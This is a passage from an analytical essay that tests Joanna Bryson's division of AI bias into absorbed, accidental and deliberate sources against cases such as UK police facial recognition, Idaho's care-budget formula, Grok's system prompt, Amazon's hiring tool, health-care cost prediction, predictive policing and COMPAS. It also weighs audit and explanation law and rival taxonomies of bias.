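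Logging and iterating partly answer the objection, because complaints can reveal a group that nobody thought to test. This works for soap dispensers, whose users notice immediately when no soap comes out. It works much less well for a police search, where people may never learn that a program put their photograph on a list and so need someone else to check the records.

### When people keep a bias they know about

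The British police program also shows that a bias can persist even when it is easy to correct. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which, according to its own documents, significantly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Police forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. Some of the lost matches were presumably wrong, so these figures alone do not show how much good police work the higher threshold prevented.

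A newer version of the software was also available. Its maker told Biometric Update that upgrades since the police version had "significantly minimized bias" (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office instead bought another company's program, which the department's summary describes as having settings with no significant variation between groups. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, did not hear of the bias until late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

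In November 2026, police inspectors found that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, adds that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake.

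The bias probably began as an accident. After October 2024 it was also a choice, because police leaders knew about it and accepted it to get more leads. They do not seem to have wanted Black women in particular to face more false matches, so this falls short of what Bryson means by deliberate bias. But more testing would not have helped, since the tests had already found the problem.

### Deliberate bias and the case for audit

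Bryson's example of deliberate bias is a newly elected politician who wants to cut taxes and decides to fund the cuts by taking money from people who voted for someone else. If a test revealed the unequal treatment, this politician would conclude only that the system was working. The remedy therefore has to give power to people outside the organisation that uses the system. A right to explanation lets those affected find out how a system reached a decision about them, due process lets them challenge the decision, and an audit lets someone with authority examine the whole system.

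Intent is hard to prove. The Scientific American opinion article *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident* points out that someone could train a system on data they know to be biased and then plausibly deny meaning any harm, a tactic close to what legal scholars call "masking". Bryson told Alston that only accountability and logging can show whether a person introduced a bias on purpose or by mistake.

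Bryson's 2019 chapter explains why there is always a person to hold accountable. AI is an artefact, so people made it and are by default responsible for it. This is still true of machine learning, because people choose the learning method and the data, decide how much testing is adequate and when to release the system, and can document each of these decisions. Bryson also argues that punishing the machine would achieve nothing. Law works by threatening people with losses they dread, such as prison or disgrace, and a programmer can make a machine print "Don't put me in jail!" without making it dread anything. If courts accepted an AI system as the responsible party, its owners could use it to avoid liability, as they might use a shell company.

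Bryson rejects the common objection that modern systems are too complicated for anyone to explain, so a duty to explain them would amount to a ban. She replies that financial auditors have never had to explain the synapses of a company's accountants. They check whether people followed proper procedures and kept proper accounts. An auditor of AI can likewise examine the records of how people built and tested a system, and can vary the inputs to see what changes the output. To find out whether a lending program penalises women, for example, an auditor could submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex.

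This is a good answer to the objection about complexity, but it works better for finding out what people did than why they did it. The chapter suggests that developers could record even their motivation for building a system, but anyone rigging one would record a respectable motive. Bryson's partial solution is to make concealment itself an offence. The law could treat a failure to provide for accountability as negligence, and needless obscurity as a deliberate evasion of responsibility. A court could then act without having to prove anyone's motive.

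Bryson has also become more specific about who should answer for a system. In the 2017 post, she mentioned "evil programmers" first, and in the Facebook talk she suggested that computer scientists might need licences, as architects do. In InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026), she says that some people now put too much responsibility on programmers, and that liability ultimately belongs to the company that developed the software.

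### Idaho's formula and Grok's instructions

Bryson's main example of the legal remedy comes from Idaho, where the state used a formula to set the budgets for disabled people's care. Some budgets suddenly fell by as much as 42 percent. When people complained, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it intellectual property. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, and the formula turned out to be "a mess", as Bryson told Alston. She told the story right after her example of the vengeful politician, which makes it sound like a case of deliberate bias.

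The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, points to error. In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated the participants' right to due process. The ACLU's lawyer, Richard Eppink, later said that officials had discarded about two-thirds of their historical records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense, then built the formula on the rest. He also described statistical flaws in the formula itself, and unexplained differences between regions that the state's own testing had found. Poor data and poor rules are the two kinds of accidental bias in Bryson's definition. However, the central complaint was that the budgets were arbitrary, which is not quite the same as favouring one group over another.

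Bryson is right that due process solved the problem, but the case shows that her remedies do not correspond exactly to her sources of bias. Correcting Idaho's mistake required the remedy for deliberate bias, because the state would not let outsiders see the formula. Until the lawsuit, the people who had lost money could not have known whether the cause was incompetence or malice.

Intent is much clearer in the case of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised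 to publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

These measures are close to what Bryson recommends, except that xAI chose them itself and no outside auditor checked its account. The company's statement did not name the person responsible or give a motive. Publishing the prompts proved useful two months later, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler. Outsiders could see in them that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and the company then deleted that line.

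A system prompt is also a set of explicit rules in plain language, much like the ones Bryson wants developers to use against absorbed bias. The Grok case shows that one person can easily introduce bias on purpose through such rules by writing a sentence. That bias is also easy to find if somebody outside the company can read the rules.

### Explanation and audit in law

When Bryson demanded a right to explanation in 2017, it was unclear whether European law already contained one. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people who face a fully automated decision the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. It mentions an explanation only in a recital, a part of the preamble that lawyers usually treat as non-binding guidance.

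The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what to disclose. Idaho's refusal would have conflicted with this rule. The judgment also supports Bryson's argument that an organisation can explain a decision without explaining every computation behind it.

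The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that influence hiring and credit. Article 10 addresses accidental bias by requiring training and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of a system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. Both articles were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Bryson told InfoQ that the Act essentially demands decent engineering practice, and that its audits examine process rather than what each neuron in a network is doing.

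The British government announced an independent watchdog for police facial recognition in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a week before the inspectors' findings became public.

New York City has had an audit law for longer, and its record is poor. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit and publish a summary. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and outsiders cannot easily check, so the other 373 did not necessarily break it. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance,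 while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Even full compliance would leave gaps, because the audits compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity but not by disability. In the 2026 experiments, many aligned language models favoured women and Black candidates but marked down disabled ones. A hiring model that did the same could be audited without anyone noticing the penalty for disability.

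## Whether three sources are the right division

Few scholars seem to have cited Bryson's post. Katyal did, in the law article that gives the post's date, but the *Science* study is far better known. Turner (2019), in *Robot Rules*, a book on regulating AI, cites the study but not the post in a chapter that discusses bias. Edwards (2020), in *The quest to make AI less prejudiced*, also starts from the study but singles out two causes of bias, historical prejudice and unrepresentative data, neither of which has to be deliberate. Most of those who took up the three sources wrote for businesses.

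### How practitioners used the scheme

dcHR.tech endorsed the three sources and the call for audit. It thought absorbed bias especially dangerous in recruitment software, because the founders' experience and opinions shape such products so heavily. DataIQ put much the same thing in a different category. When the AI specialist Inma Martinez said that programmers build their own view of the world into a system's goals, DataIQ counted this as accidental bias.

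DataIQ also applied the categories to a real failure. In October 2017, a Black American woman living in China found that WeChat had translated a neutral term for a Black foreigner as the N-word. DataIQ concluded that the bias could be implicit or accidental. It could easily be both. A program that learns from human writing will learn slurs, and a developer who checked how it translated terms for ethnic groups might have caught this one.

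The categories overlap because "absorbed" describes where an association came from, while "accidental" and "deliberate" describe what people did. A developer can absorb a prejudice from culture and carelessly release it, or notice it and keep it on purpose.

Fast Forward Labs changed the scheme by replacing deliberate bias with "unintended consequences", which were already part of accidental bias. As a result, its version no longer covers bias that someone wants. Bryson wanted outsiders with authority to examine a system, but Fast Forward Labs recommends software that helps developers and users understand why a model gave a particular answer. That is useful to someone who wants to fix the model, but the politician in Bryson's example could also use it to check that the money was still coming from the intended people.

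Fast Forward Labs recommends correcting absorbed bias by balancing the training data, because it treats bias in the world as a shortage of examples from some groups. Balancing doesn't remove prejudice in the examples themselves. Suppose a company hired 200 of 1,000 male applicants and 10 of 100 equally qualified women. Including each woman's record ten times gives the program 1,000 applicants of each sex, but it still learns that the company hired 20 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women. To correct the rates, someone would have to decide what they should have been. Rebalancing the data would hide that decision, which Bryson wants people to write down as a rule.

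Fast Forward Labs added the useful advice that developers should think about the world in which people will use a system, because one that works as designed in the lab may produce unexpected results outside it. Bryson's three categories have no obvious place for such failures.

### Other ways of dividing bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum also divided bias into three categories, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), and *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) still refers to them. *How Can Algorithms Be Biased?* (2022) explains that preexisting bias comes from society or from the makers' attitudes, conscious or not. Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from design choices, and emergent bias appears after release, when knowledge or the setting changes. One of Friedman and Nissenbaum's examples is a booking system that American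 travel agents used in the 1980s. It favoured connecting flights on a single airline, which put foreign airlines at a disadvantage because few of them flew within the United States and agents mostly booked whatever appeared on the first screen.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, goes through the steps of building a predictive model. An organisation decides what to predict, collects and labels examples, and chooses which facts about people to use, some of which may act as proxies for race or sex. Barocas and Selbst add "masking", in which someone discriminates on purpose through one of these steps and makes the result look like a mistake. Bias can therefore enter at the same steps whether it is accidental or deliberate, and proxies make deliberate bias easier to hide. Edwards reports that as recently as 2016, Facebook let advertisers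 target people by race through a category called "ethnic affinity".

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" neutrally, as Bryson does, but defines it as deviation from a standard. Two of its five categories concern how people use a system. "Transfer context bias" arises when they use it somewhere it was not designed for, such as a rural clinic instead of a research hospital, and "interpretation bias" arises when they misread its output. Harini Suresh and John Guttag divide the whole machine-learning process into stages. Their "historical bias", which can occur even when developers measure and sample the world perfectly, is close to Bryson's absorbed bias. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the American standards agency NIST, puts institutional bias in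 a separate category.

In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) object that Danks and London's definition of bias as deviation from a standard would make every crime a bias, since crimes deviate from legal standards. They define bias as a violation of a symmetry standard, such as a requirement to treat two groups alike, and ask what makes some biases unacceptable.

| Scheme | Categories | What it sorts by |
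|---|---|---|
| Bryson | Absorbed, accidental, deliberate | Mainly what people did: nothing unusual, something careless, or something intended |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Preexisting, technical, emergent | When bias arises: before the design, during it, or in use |
| Barocas and Selbst | Choice of target, training data, choice of features, proxies, masking | Steps in building a model, plus hidden intent |
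| Danks and London | Training data, focus, processing, transfer context, interpretation | Where a deviation enters the system or its use |
| Suresh and Guttag | Historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation, deployment | Stage of the machine-learning process |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Systemic, statistical, human | Where bias is found: in institutions, in computation, or in people's thinking |
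| Waters and Honenberger | Error, unfair inequality, process | Why a bias is unacceptable |

The similarities to Bryson's scheme are not evidence that anyone borrowed from it. Two of these schemes are older than her post, and Danks and London's appeared in the same year. The view that some bias is harmless or necessary is also widespread, and appears in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (2026).

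Danks and London's neutral definition of bias exposes a problem with Bryson's third category, deliberate bias. They describe "ethical governors", which change what a learning program would otherwise do so that it respects moral norms. They count these governors as a bias that designers introduce on purpose, yet the governors closely resemble the explicit rules that Bryson proposes for absorbed bias. Danks and London also suggest that developers might deliberately train a health-care system on data that shows how care should be distributed instead of how it is. A bias is therefore not wrong just because it is deliberate. Waters and Honenberger's questions about accuracy, fairness and process would help to distinguish a protective rule from a vindictive one.

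Bryson's definition of bias, an expectation drawn from experience, also fits absorbed bias much better than deliberate bias. A politician who takes money away from opponents' voters does not need any expectations about them.

### Amazon, health care and policing

Bryson's sources are hard to separate in real systems, as three well-known cases show.

Amazon began building software to rate job applicants in 2014, according to a 2018 report by Reuters. The company trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs such as "executed", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the program treat particular words neutrally but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways. The company had abandoned the project by 2017 and, as Edwards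 notes, told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The bias in Amazon's hiring tool was absorbed from a male-dominated industry, but it was also accidental, because Amazon chose to learn what makes a good applicant from records that included few women. The company tried something like Bryson's remedy for absorbed bias by correcting individual words. This failed because many other words still indicated gender, which is also largely why removing gender from word embeddings failed. Testing, Bryson's remedy for accidental bias, worked better because it gave Amazon a reason to drop the tool, although it did not make the tool fair.

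The health-care case began with a questionable choice of what to predict. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It did not use race as an input. In a 2019 Science paper, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, including the economist Sendhil Mullainathan from the résumé study, examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital.

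Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Edwards attributes the gap to causes including lower incomes, less flexible work and transport, and discrimination by medical staff. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

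In Bryson's terms this was mainly an accidental bias, because treating cost as a measure of need is a poorly reasoned rule. The cost gap came from society, as an absorbed bias does, but through unequal access to doctors rather than associations in people's language. A rule that filtered the output could have compensated for that gap but not removed its cause. Better engineering reduced the measured bias by 84 percent when Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer tried a new target that combined health with cost.

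However, ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it passed the test its makers had set. Finding the problem meant asking whether cost was the right thing to predict, which outside researchers with access to medical records did. As in Idaho, outsiders exposed a mistake, which is the job Bryson gives to audits.

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated one such program on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The program would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

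Patrols can then make the records worse. Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Their model represents each recorded crime as a ball in an urn. Every day, the police draw a ball at random and patrol the district it stands for. If they find a crime there, they add another ball for that district. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but A starts with 60 balls and B with 40. On average, A keeps its 60 percent share however long the process runs, so the police never learn from the data that crime is equal. If A has even slightly more crime than B, its share eventually approaches 100 percent.

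Prejudiced policing may have produced the original 60–40 split, which would make the split an absorbed bias. The failure to foresee the loop is a design error and therefore accidental. But the loop starts only when police act on the predictions, so Friedman and Nissenbaum's term "emergent" describes it better than any of Bryson's. The loop would also preserve a split that had arisen by chance.

Bryson's remedy for accidental bias could even do harm here. She tells developers to keep logs and keep improving the system, but logs of where police found crime would seem to confirm the predictions, and retraining on them drives the loop. Ensign and colleagues found that adding crimes reported by residents weakens the effect without eliminating it. Their solution gives less weight to a crime found where police were likely to be anyway. If district A gets 60 percent of patrols and district B gets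 40, and police find 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, dividing each count by the district's share of patrols gives 100 for both. Careful engineers can do this, but only if they notice that the system influences its own data.

### Responsibility and the choice of goal

The best argument for Bryson's scheme is that it helps identify who is responsible for a bias and what they can do about it. An engineer can use a label such as Suresh and Guttag's "measurement bias" to locate a problem, but not to decide who should answer for the harm. Bryson's categories lead readers to ask, as a court would, whether anyone should have noticed the problem and whether anyone intended it. In her 2019 chapter, Bryson describes the legal purpose of transparency as making sure that "human blame can be correctly apportioned".

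More detailed schemes have weaknesses too. *A Bias Network Approach (BNA) to Encourage Ethical Reflection Among AI Developers* criticises the "isolationist" habit of tying each bias to one or a few stages of development. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, sources of bias rarely operate independently. Bryson's scheme does not depend on stages, but it pairs each source with a remedy, and the hard cases show that people often need to combine remedies.

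The most serious objection to the scheme is that it neglects the choice of goal, the setting in which people use a system, and the institutions around it. Schwartz and colleagues argue that current efforts concentrate on data and algorithms and overlook institutions and human behaviour. The British police case supports their argument. Investigators who mistook a match for evidence would have made the same error with a perfectly balanced program, and the police chiefs restored the lower threshold in response to pressure for more leads.

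Bryson partly answers the objection about setting in her later work. In the 2019 chapter, she argues that whoever chooses to let a system operate autonomously should be the one to face jail or a fine if it breaks the law. A clinic that used a program designed for a large hospital would then share responsibility for the results, even if the program's developers had been careful.

The choice of goal is harder to fit into Bryson's three sources. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Dignum and Bensch call it "specification bias" and note that the choice may be biased intentionally or unintentionally. Bryson came close to the problem when she told Alston that researchers could not work out why programs that predict reoffending performed so badly. She wondered whether their makers were poor programmers or the bias was intentional.

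There is a third explanation for COMPAS, the best known of these programs. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher-risk. *How Can Algorithms Be Biased?* attributes the difference to the designers' decision to optimise predictive success. An invented example shows how this can happen without error or malice.

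| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled wrongly | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, the label is correct for 80 percent of the people who receive it, and the program misses a fifth of the reoffenders. But it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in Group A who will not reoffend, or 20 percent, and only 4 of the 80 in Group B, or 5 percent. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can make all three measures equal across them.

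Someone must therefore decide which kind of equality matters most. More careful testing can't settle this, and an audit can show only what the company chose and who chose it. Bryson believes societies should settle such questions by explicit negotiation, but none of her three remedies requires negotiation before a company picks the goal.
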